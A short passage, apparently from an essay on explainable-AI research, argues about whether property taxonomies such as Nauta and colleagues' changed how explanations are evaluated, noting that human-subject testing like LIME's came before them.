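Other cases also show that taxonomies can change what individual researchers do. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* cites work by Förster and colleagues, who improved an explanation method by alternating between formal measures and tests with people. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* went through Nauta and colleagues' twelve properties to decide how to test explanations of a model's uncertainty. The effect on formal measurement is the easiest to see, because lists of properties can be turned into software, while recruiting loan officers or doctors is as expensive as it was before the taxonomies.

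However, the move away from anecdotes took place between 2016 and 2020, so Nauta's properties, which appeared in 2022, can't explain it. Researchers also didn't need a taxonomy to start testing with people. The 2016 paper that introduced LIME, which Miller and colleagues praise for its series of experiments on human behaviour, came out a year before Doshi-Velez and Kim's.
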